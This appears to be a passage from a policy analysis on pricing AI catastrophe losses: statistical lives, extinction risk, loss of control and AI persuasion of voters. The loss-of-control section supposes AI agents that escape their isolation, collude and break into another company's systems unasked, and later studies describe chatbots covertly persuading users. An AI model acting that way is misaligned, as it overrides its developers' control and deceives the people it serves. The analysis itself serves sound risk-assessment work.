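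Some risk analysts instead raise the death toll to a power before multiplying by the VSL. A power above 1 expresses catastrophe aversion by giving each death more weight as the toll rises, and a power below 1 gives each death less. Rheinberger estimated a power of 0.84 from people's choices about road accidents. That power would cut the loss from 100,000 deaths from $1.42 trillion to $225 billion, though a toll that high is far outside the range of the survey. A power of 1.1 would raise the loss to $4.5 trillion, so the seemingly small difference between the two powers changes the loss twentyfold.

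People may dread deliberate attacks more than accidents, and so value preventing the resulting deaths more highly. Robinson and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of dread, control and uncertainty about the odds, and concluded that people might value preventing a terrorism death at up to twice the usual VSL. At that rate, preventing 100,000 deaths would be valued at $2.84 trillion. The researchers set aside a few much larger ratios, including one from a Japanese survey in which deaths from nuclear disasters counted 60 times as much as deaths from routine power generation, because respondents had apparently ignored how unlikely the disasters were. The only study of terrorism itself found that people valued preventing terrorism deaths no more highly than traffic deaths, but valued preventing either about twice as highly as deaths in natural disasters.

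*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* instead recommends using the ordinary VSL and adding the economic, social and psychological side effects case by case. This suits a loss distribution better because the analyst would count fear twice if it both raised the value assigned to each death and appeared as a separate loss.

### Who can pay, and for what

Income limits what people can pay, and the limit starts to matter as risks grow. At the same rate, someone who pays $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk would pay $142,000 to remove a 1-in-100 risk and $1.42 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk, which is more than most people have. Their VSL for large risks would therefore be lower, even though they want to live just as much. Asking how much compensation they would accept for bearing the risk removes the limit, but many people would refuse any sum for near-certain death.

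The forecast epidemic is still small enough for the method. If all 100,000 deaths fell among roughly 340 million Americans, a 1.5% annual probability of the epidemic would give each person a 1-in-227,000 chance of dying from it each year. At the official VSL, each would pay about $63 a year to remove that risk, which people can afford. These payments add up to the same $21.3 billion as in the table.

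The loss when an epidemic actually happens is harder to interpret. Ten million deaths, the top of Righetti's range, come to $142 trillion, more than four times what the US economy produces in a year. No developer, insurer or government could hold that much capital. A regulator can still use the figure to compare dangers, but not to set the size of a fund. The loss from extinction is even harder to interpret, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

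An epidemic would also cross borders, and people in poorer countries can pay less for safety. Wage studies from the US and elsewhere suggest that the VSL rises by 0.46% to 0.61% for each 1% rise in income. At that rate, a country with a tenth of US income would have a VSL of about $3.5 million to $4.9 million. If the VSL instead rose in proportion to income, it would be $1.42 million, and the same 100,000 deaths would cost $142 billion there and $1.42 trillion in the US. A developer could then reduce its capital requirement by showing that its likely victims live in poorer countries.

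US agencies avoid this problem domestically by using the same VSL for rich and poor Americans, for reasons of fairness. An AI regulator could do the same for the whole world, but the figure would no longer measure what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, which was the original argument for using it.

Deaths are also only part of the damage. Robinson and colleagues describe an analysis of a US border-security rule in which deaths made up between 52% and 66% of the losses from terrorism that the analysts could price. Non-fatal injuries, property damage and business disruption made up the rest. Applying the same shares here would raise the $1.42 trillion to between $2.2 trillion and $2.7 trillion, though an epidemic would probably damage less property and disrupt more business than a bomb. The analysts left out fear, which Robinson and colleagues think may be among the most important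 consequences of terrorism and need not grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

### The case against any price

The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling made the best-known ethical case against valuing lives in dollars in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that life is not a commodity. Nobody can buy the right to kill someone, at $14.2 million or any other price, so a figure that resembles a price is misleading. They reject the defence that the VSL prices only risks, because a risk imposed on enough people kills some of them, and those deaths are just as real when the victims are anonymous. They also think that monetization favours polluters in practice, because the costs of protection are easy to state in dollars and many of its benefits are not.

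This objection to the wage evidence is especially strong for AI misuse. Workers in dangerous jobs have at least some choice and get extra pay, while victims of an epidemic started with the help of an AI model would have neither.

Sunstein and Viscusi reply that regulators put a price on preventing deaths even when they refuse to name it. Suppose a regulator orders a $1 billion safeguard that should prevent 50 deaths and rejects another $1 billion safeguard that should prevent 40. It has accepted a cost of $20 million per death prevented and refused a cost of $25 million, even if nobody calculated those figures. AI laws and company policies imply such prices too. Stating the price at least lets people object to it, and helps a regulator avoid spending $100 million to prevent one death while refusing to spend $1 million to prevent another.

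Putting an explicit price on deaths can also lead to more protection. Viscusi recalls in *Pricing Lives* (2018) that US agencies used to value a death mainly by the victim's lost earnings. In the early 1980s, his VSL estimates raised the calculated benefits of a proposed rule on labelling dangerous chemicals at work about tenfold, and the rule passed the government's cost-benefit test after previously failing it.

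The reply is convincing for deciding how much to spend on prevention. Sunstein concedes that the argument from willingness to pay is strongest when the people a rule protects also bear its cost, as when passengers pay for safer cars through higher prices. With AI misuse, the developer and its customers would bear most of the cost of safeguards, while the potential victims include people who have never used the product. Those people's willingness to pay for safety is therefore a weak guide to what the developer owes them.

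Unlike a fee, a capital requirement also lets the developer keep the money, so the developer has not bought permission to cause deaths. Ackerman and Heinzerling's objection would be much stronger if a regulator allowed the release of a dangerous model just because its developer held enough capital.

### Two official changes in 2026

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates products such as toys and furniture, changed its price for a child's death twice in two years. CPSC's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) announced a value per statistical life (VSL) for children of about $26 million, twice the adult figure. Commissioner Trumka, who valued children's lives highly and expected the change to save many of them, defended it in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value*.

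The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it objected that the doubling rested on only four surveys, some of them of parents in cities such as Milan and Orlando, and that none concerned product safety. It added that the value of a person's life would halve on their eighteenth birthday. Viscusi had told the commission that the proposal had no sound rationale, and Lisa Robinson, whose research the commission had used, had warned that the ratio was uncertain. The limited evidence and the sudden drop at 18 are real weaknesses. But using a single VSL for all ages is also a choice, since existing surveys tend to find a higher value for children.

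Doubling the value for children would have had a large effect on an AI loss distribution. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, a quarter of them children, the loss would be $1.3 trillion at the commission's adult VSL, and the doubled value would add $325 billion. The withdrawal would lower the estimated loss from the same epidemic by that $325 billion.

EPA (2026) went further in its January economic analysis of new pollution limits for gas turbines. It announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone until it was confident enough in the modelling, though it would still report the tons of pollution. It said its earlier estimates had given the public a "false sense of precision". It particularly criticized using one national average benefit per ton, because a ton of pollution harms more people near a city than in a desert. It also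 considers the effects of pollution below the national air-quality standards too uncertain.

Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, reported that in 2024 the EPA had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million for a stricter version of the rule. The final analysis gives no dollar figure for health benefits, but it estimates the industry's net savings at $34 million to $87 million over eight years, at a 3% discount rate.

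Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, answer that the EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, after repeated outside review. They note that the agency still states compliance costs in dollars, with only a few lines about the uncertainty, though these are uncertain too. They argue that leaving out only the dollar value of benefits tilts the analysis towards weaker rules. Hubbell has a stake in the dispute, having led the team that built the EPA's software for estimating health benefits. The argument is still sound, because a wider range is the remedy for false precision, and better local modelling is the remedy for an average that hides local differences.

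The immediate legal effect was small. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm advisory, explains that the Clean Air Act mostly requires the EPA to set limits without weighing costs against the dollar value of health. The EPA based the turbine limits on the available technology and its cost. A regulator can therefore protect lives without a VSL, by requiring the best available safeguards or a margin of safety. But a rule that set capital from a monetary loss distribution would need a dollar value for deaths, because a harm without one would add nothing to the total.

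The EPA kept the VSL. It objected mainly to the estimates of how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes, even though those estimates rest on decades of studies of real populations. Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics rest on weaker evidence, namely small surveys and models of events that have not happened. A regulator that applied the EPA's new standard to AI would leave deaths from these epidemics out of the loss distribution, and the developer would hold no capital against them.

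## Can human extinction or loss of control be given a price?

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is based on what people pay to avoid small risks to their own lives, so in principle it also covers a small risk that everyone dies at once. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a VSL of $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. Americans who believed that AI carried a 1% risk of extinction should therefore give up more than a year's output to remove it, even if they cared only about themselves.

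Jones, an economist at Stanford, cites Covid-19 as a precedent. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, the US limited economic activity and gave up nearly 4% of a year's output.

### How much to spend

The $100,000 is what removing the whole risk would be worth. Actual safety spending removes only part of it, so Jones builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. Extinction then either happens or does not, with probability

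δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where x is spending on safety, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. In the main case δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending an entire year's output would eliminate half of the removable part, or a quarter of a percentage point. The person spends up to the point where the last dollar buys as much in survival as it costs in lost consumption.

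Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life reduces the best spending level to 8.3%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level is 5.9%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending reduced it too little.

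These percentages look too high for the model's own inputs. Spending 15.8% for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person, but it reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which measures the value of life in years of consumption but safety spending as a share of a ten-year period. With both in years, the optimal spending in the main case is zero, because even the first dollar buys well under a dollar's worth of safety.

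The $100,000 figure still holds after this correction, but it isn't enough to determine whether to spend anything. That also depends on how much each dollar spent reduces the risk, and Jones assumed a value for that.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assume that safety is much cheaper and apply the US government's ordinary cost-benefit rules to three dangers together. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a risk of about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, when the world population is under 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one is about 1% per decade.

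They then propose a package of measures, such as AI safety research, early detection of new pathogens and steps to prevent nuclear war. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range at the time, and discount the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, which gives $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, so the package passes the test even if benefits to future generations and foreigners are excluded.

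The 0.1 points are a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly by calling it a low bar. The figure covers all three dangers, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemize, so the calculation is little help in assessing AI alone. It does show how much the price of safety matters, because the package reduces each person's risk of death about fifteen times as much per dollar as spending does in Jones's main case.

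### How much risk to accept

Economists have also approached the price from the other side, by asking how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for the benefits of AI. If W₀ is total human welfare without advanced AI and W₁ is welfare with it, provided that everyone survives, the gamble is worthwhile as long as the risk p satisfies

(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁. It depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into welfare, and in particular on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, welfare rises without limit as people get richer. Above 1, welfare has an upper bound, and if people are already near it, even infinite wealth adds little.

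Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner deciding for humanity. Their preferred assumptions are a risk aversion of 1.5, a 3% annual discount rate, and AI that raises annual economic growth from 1.75% to 30%. Under these assumptions, the planner accepts a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, makes a similar calculation with 10% annual growth, and also considers AI that halves the ordinary death rate. The highest acceptable risks are as follows.

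| Risk aversion | Jones, faster growth | Jones, faster growth and longer lives | Growiec and Prettner, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not calculated | not calculated | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | not calculated |

Longer lives make such a difference because they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

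At a risk aversion of 2, the two calculations for faster growth differ by a factor of more than 4,000. Most of the gap comes from the value assigned to a year of life. Jones sets it at six times a year's consumption, to match the value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner's reported thresholds fit their formula only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. Presumably they entered consumption in dollars and set the minimum at one dollar. At that ratio and their preferred risk aversion, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Replacing 430 with Jones's six in their formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

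Growiec and Prettner also calculate that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later. That figure assumes a risk aversion of 1, and at higher values the planner would give up more. They present the two chances as matching AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimate, but the chances apply only once AI has taken over, which they treat as very unlikely in their own illustration of his view. The total risk in that illustration is 0.01%, about a two-hundredth of the risk they priced, and the planner would give up far less to avoid it.

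### Why a willingness to pay is not a loss

A loss distribution needs a dollar amount for the loss if the event happens. For extinction, an analyst could multiply 330 million Americans by $10 million each and get $3.3 quadrillion, nearly 120 years of US output. Unlike the $100,000, which is what a living person would give up beforehand to improve the odds, this figure is supposed to be the damage after extinction, when nobody is left to suffer a financial loss or to claim or spend compensation.

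The VSL does not support the second figure, because it applies only to small changes in the chance of survival. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) can use it for pandemics because each person's chance of dying is small even in a severe one, whereas extinction would kill everyone.

A bank's capital is useful after a default because depositors are still there to be repaid. An AI developer's capital, however large, could not compensate anyone after human extinction. Requiring the developer to hold capital could still reduce the risk beforehand if the cost of raising it discouraged the developer from building a dangerous system, but the requirement would then be working as a tax.

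Future generations are another difficulty, because the VSL counts only what living people would pay. Jones's earlier paper treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people would not treat the two alike. After the second disaster, the survivors could have children and rebuild.

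Counting future people changes the result a great deal. In the 2025 model, adding one future generation of equal size raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of output to 29.5%. (The unit problem affects both figures, but the direction is clear.) In the 2023 model, giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. For AI that brings unlimited wealth at once, with a risk aversion of 2, Jones finds that discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

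Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave future generations out of their main calculation. They argue that a government that treated the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and would be voted out. They would instead count what living people are willing to pay on behalf of the future. At $5 a year per American, this would fund $1.65 billion a year of projects such as refuges in which survivors could rebuild civilization.

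That willingness may be hard to measure. In a survey they cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long term, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. A regulator could get very different values for the same event by rewording the question.

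### Adding catastrophes together

Even if each catastrophe had an agreed value, a regulator could not simply add the values up. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two catastrophes, each certain to halve consumption at a future date. Society would give up 40% of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent either one alone. It would give up 60% to prevent both, rather than 80%, because people have less left after the first sacrifice and each further cut hurts more.

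Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because preventing one catastrophe is worth 40% of consumption. But once society has prevented one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, so the best policy is to prevent only one. In another of their examples, with three catastrophes, the best policy is to prevent only the two lesser ones, even though society should choose the worst if it could prevent just one.

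The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on what else might go wrong. If only one of the two catastrophes were coming, society would give up 33% instead of 40% to prevent it. The second threat makes people poorer in expectation, so the consumption they can save is worth more to them. By the same logic, the value of preventing an AI disaster depends on the chances of nuclear war and pandemics, which no AI developer controls.

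Analysts can safely add up losses the size of a $100 million cyberattack, because they are too small to change how much a dollar is worth to society. This method fails for losses that are large relative to the whole economy, and those losses would dominate an expected shortfall.

### Loss of control that people survive

People could survive a loss of control and live, perhaps comfortably, under AI systems they can no longer correct or switch off. Some of what they could lose is much easier to value in money than the rest.

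| What people lose | Available price | What the price leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | VSL | What people would pay to avoid large or certain risks of death |
| Property | Market value or replacement cost | The loss of the courts and markets that make ownership worth something |
| The ability to correct mistakes | Cost of replacing the AI system, while replacement is still possible | The harm from every later mistake that people can no longer undo |
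| Political self-government | None | Almost everything |

A company can price the right to reverse a decision, such as the right to close an unprofitable mine, because it can estimate future metal prices and the cost of closure. To price the ability to correct an AI system, an analyst would need to list the mistakes the system might make over an indefinite future, with a probability and a cost for each. Self-government is even harder to price, because the cost of running elections does not measure the value of the right to vote.

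Growiec and Prettner don't price loss of control separately in their model. They count permanent disempowerment as "doom" along with extinction, so people who survive under a hostile AI contribute as little to welfare as the dead. AI also takes over the important decisions permanently in their best scenario, but there it has the right goals, so people survive and consumption grows rapidly. Since welfare in the model depends only on survival and consumption, losing self-government doesn't reduce welfare in the best scenario, while in the doom scenarios the planner treats disempowerment as a total loss. A plausible value lies somewhere between, but the model can't be used to estimate it.

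Smaller failures of control do cost money, but the amount can be misleading. Suppose a developer is testing a large group of AI agents that are meant to be isolated from one another. The agents find a way to communicate and, without being asked, work together to break into another company's computers.

The direct costs of such a break-in are investigation, repairs and perhaps legal claims. They would be much the same if human criminals got in by the same route and did the same things. But this incident would also show that AI agents can evade their isolation and act together against their developer's intentions. The direct costs would not reflect this evidence about the probability of much larger losses.

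The imaginary developer from earlier has a 0.1% annual chance of a $10 billion loss. If an incident convinces analysts that the chance is 0.2%, the expected annual loss rises by $10 million, whether the incident cost $50,000 or $5 million. A loss database that recorded only the damage would list the $50,000 incident as a minor claim, even though it was a serious warning. Courts could add punitive damages for a near miss, but the amount would reflect a judgement about the danger rather than the damage done.

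### Is a rough price better than none?

The best argument for pricing extinction is that even a very rough price can settle a spending decision. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, $10 billion of work on AI safety and governance would pay for itself, for Americans alive today, if it had a 1-in-52,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe within the decade. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1% per decade. Even if the true risk were a tenth of that, the work would have to remove only about a fiftieth of it, so the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact VSL or risk estimate. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, compared with the $1 billion a year that $10 billion would provide over a decade. Without a price, a government would probably count the benefit of such work as zero.

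The best argument against pricing extinction is that a price also implies how much benefit would justify risking it. In the simplest version of Jones's 2023 model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and adds a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. At a risk aversion of 1, the best policy is to run it for forty years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the annual risk is 2% instead, the best policy is never to start. With unlimited wealth on offer, a risk aversion of 1 or less justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones calls this unappealing and prefers higher values, which many economists also use for other reasons. But this treats an implausible answer about extinction as evidence against the utility function, so the price depends heavily on the moral judgement it was supposed to replace.

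A price also doesn't settle who has the right to accept the risk. Growiec and Prettner warn that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to accept it, and that these people may be exceptionally willing to take risks. Everyone else would bear the same risk without having agreed to it.

This objection is weak against using a price to set a safety budget, but much stronger against a rule that lets a developer take the risk once it holds enough capital. Such a rule would also be erratic. Suppose a regulator entered $3.3 quadrillion as the loss from extinction. At an annual probability of one in a million, that entry alone would give a 99% expected shortfall of $330 billion. At one in ten thousand, it would give $33 trillion, more than the US produces in a year, and no developer could operate. With the price fixed, the capital requirement would depend entirely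 on a probability that no one has been able to measure.

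## Can damage to public knowledge, trust and rights be priced?

Some epistemic damage causes losses that can be measured in money. If a criminal clones a relative's voice and talks a pensioner into transferring $20,000, the loss is $20,000, and an analyst can record it with other cybercrime. False information can also move markets, as in May 2023, when a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down US share prices. Investors who sold during the dip lost exact sums, although much of that money went to the buyers.

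The loss from a bad decision can be priced when the decision is a purchase. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that a fifth of the books were sponsored. If a chatbot steers a reader to a $15 book when a $10 one would have suited them equally well, the reader loses $5. Refusing a vaccine is harder to price, but an analyst could at least apply the value of a statistical life to the resulting deaths, while neither method works for a badly informed vote.

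Trust has a price where it affects trade, as when a bank that savers distrust must offer them higher interest, but trust in elections has no such price. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a study that asked people in the US and UK to imagine that a human campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them about a political issue. It reports penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI, but these penalties are differences in survey ratings, which no market converts into dollars.

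When a public gets worse at making decisions through debate, the harm has no market price, and risk analysts tend to leave it out. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that insurance underwriters estimate losses for detailed stories of AI catastrophes. It acknowledges that harms with no common measure are an obstacle, but none of its four example categories (infrastructure, energy, biological risks and military escalation) is damage to public debate.

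AI-generated persuasion before an election is a useful test case for any pricing method. It could damage trust and deliberation without costing anyone money, and researchers have measured its effect on opinions in some detail.

### How far AI moves opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. AI moved opinions about 13 points more than a non-political chat did. It moved them 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

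The advantage came from volume. When the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

When the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter several times as much as the same conversation ten months earlier.

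These participants had agreed to a conversation in a paid study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

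Covert persuasion could still be the larger danger, because the total effect also depends on how many people each kind reaches. If half of all voters used a covertly persuasive chatbot, a 1-point effect would move the electorate by half a point. Openly persuasive conversations with 1% of voters would move it by about a fifth of a point. The least certain figure is how many people either kind reaches. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns experimenting with AI texting before the US midterms, sometimes to persuade voters. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is still no evidence of the large effects outside studies.

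### From a changed opinion to a sum of money

Knowing how far opinions moved isn't enough to work out how many votes changed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations raised the signing of real petitions by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the change in opinions and the increase in signing was only 0.05. Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate link, but an analyst can't assume there is one. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

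Suppose we know that AI persuaded 2,000 people to switch from one candidate to the other in an election with a million voters. That shifts the margin by 4,000 votes, so it can change the winner only if the margin would otherwise have been smaller than that. If the winner does change, the new government might cut taxes by $1 billion and spend $1 billion less on schools. Some voters would call that a loss and others a gain, so an analyst would have to decide who should have won before counting it as damage.

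The analyst could instead define the harm by how voters are persuaded, whoever wins. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. On this view, a chatbot harms a voter if it deceives them, even if the election result stays the same, but not if it changes their mind with good arguments. This is more plausible than counting every changed mind as damage, but it removes the tax and school budgets from the calculation without providing another sum to replace them.

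Even when persuasion moves money, it may not cause a loss. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. The charity gained whatever the participants gave up.

Two other dollar figures are available, but neither measures the harm. The first is the cost of producing the effect. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) set out to compare the cost of persuading voters by chatbot with that of ordinary campaigning. If a vote costs $100 to win, a campaign spends $200,000 to win 2,000 votes, regardless of how much harm that does.

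Damage to public knowledge can also be priced by the cost of repairing it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. AI could raise belief as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the increase. A regulator could therefore estimate the cost of delivering corrections to everyone a chatbot had misled. This is probably the most defensible dollar figure for false beliefs, but it covers only beliefs that are clearly false and are corrected before people act on them, for example by voting.

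No accepted method converts a change of opinion into a sum of money. But economists have methods for valuing other things that nobody sells, and a regulator might try to use them here.

### Asking people what they would pay

Contingent valuation uses surveys to estimate how much people would pay to prevent a harm. Researchers describe the harm and a hypothetical programme that would prevent it, then ask respondents whether they would vote for the programme at a given cost to their household. The cost varies between respondents, so researchers can use the share voting yes at each cost to estimate the typical amount a household would pay. They multiply that amount by the number of households to get a total.

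The method became famous after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Many Americans who would never visit the coast still cared about it, and economists call the value of such concern passive use value. In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe a survey they developed over 18 months for the state of Alaska. Interviewers visited homes across the country, explained the damage with maps and photographs, and described a plan for ships to escort tankers. The median household was willing to pay a one-time tax of about $30 for the plan, which came to $2.8 billion nationally.

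The researchers chose the median because it is hard to distort and gives a low figure. Using the mean of the same answers gives $4.87 billion or $7.19 billion, depending on the statistical model. Exxon settled for $1 billion and separately spent more than $2 billion on cleanup and restoration.

*Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) describes a survey in which researchers interviewed 3,656 adults after the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig disaster. They gave some respondents a short list of injuries to nature and others a longer list that added injuries to dolphins, deep-water corals and young sea turtles, among other animals. Households would pay at least $136 on average to prevent the injuries on the short list and $153 to prevent those on the long one. BP's settlement included $8.8 billion for natural resources, about half of the survey's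 $17.2 billion total.

For the election, interviewers might ask households what they would pay for a programme to detect and label AI persuasion. If 130 million households would each pay $20, the programme would be valued at $2.6 billion. Interviewers for the oil spills could describe miles of oiled marsh and numbers of dead birds, but for the election they would have to describe the damage to democracy, which is itself in dispute. Respondents who thought the persuasion had helped their own party might vote against preventing it, and the persuasion might also have changed their views on whether it was harmful.

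In the Exxon survey, about 18% of respondents said without prompting that Exxon or the oil companies should pay, and they offered much less than other respondents. Their low offers reflected a view about who was responsible, rather than indifference to Alaska. Many people would probably object in the same way to paying to protect elections from AI companies.

### Answers that ignore the size of the harm

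The method's best-known critic, the economist Jerry Hausman, argues in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012) that people overstate what they would pay, that their answers depend heavily on whether researchers ask about paying or being paid, and that the answers hardly change with the size of the harm. He thinks respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly" and would give such studies zero weight in public decisions.

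The best-known evidence on whether survey answers reflect the size of the harm comes from a study that Exxon funded. William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, concluded from failures of this kind that the survey method was unfit for assessing damages. Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys* traces the usual reply that badly designed surveys cause the problem. In the bird study, for example, the researchers had told respondents that even the largest number was about 2% of the bird population. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, answer Hausman's article point by point and consider the debate open.

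The *Deepwater Horizon* survey passed its test, because people would pay more to prevent the longer list of injuries. But they would pay only 12.5% more ($153 rather than $136), and no theory specifies how large the increase should have been. If people would pay $20 to protect one election and $23 to protect a hundred, an analyst who used their answers to build a loss distribution would price the worst year only slightly above an ordinary one, and expected shortfall would leave out most of the difference in harm.

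### Other methods economists might borrow

In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, one of which is the cost. A statistical model then estimates each feature's weight, meaning how much it affects their choices. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of a dollar gives its price. If removing one undisclosed AI message a day adds 0.3 to an option's score and each extra dollar a month subtracts 0.1, people would pay $3 a month to remove the message. Pricing each feature separately helps in designing a policy. But the experiment would price only seeing fewer messages, and respondents would have to guess how the messages affect the election.

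It may be wrong to ask people what they would pay to protect a public good. They already have a right to a clean coast or a fair election, so the appropriate figure is what they would accept as compensation for losing it, which is usually more than they would pay to keep it. Carson and colleagues agree with this principle but asked about payment because respondents find it implausible that they could personally sell a public good.

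In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues valued Facebook using real payments instead of hypothetical questions. They asked users for the lowest payment they would take to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterms, and the median was about $100. They then paid a randomly chosen group to do it. These users ended up knowing less about the news, but their political views were less polarized and they were slightly happier. The $100 measures what Facebook was worth to its users, and doesn't show whether its effect on public debate was good or bad.

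*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) shows how far private and shared value can diverge. Students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would pay $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Voters might likewise accept $5 to chat with a persuasive AI system and also pay to live in a country where nobody did. Adding up the $5 payments would therefore give the wrong value for the shared good.

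Courts award money for harms that have no market price, but these awards can leave out harm to the public. In 2023, Fox News paid $787.5 million to Dominion, a maker of voting machines, to settle a defamation claim over false statements that Dominion had rigged the 2020 US election. The settlement concerned harm to the company, and voters who lost confidence in elections received nothing. US federal courts generally refuse to hear claims about an injury that all citizens share equally. If a chatbot defamed a candidate, the candidate might win damages, but the voters it misled would not.

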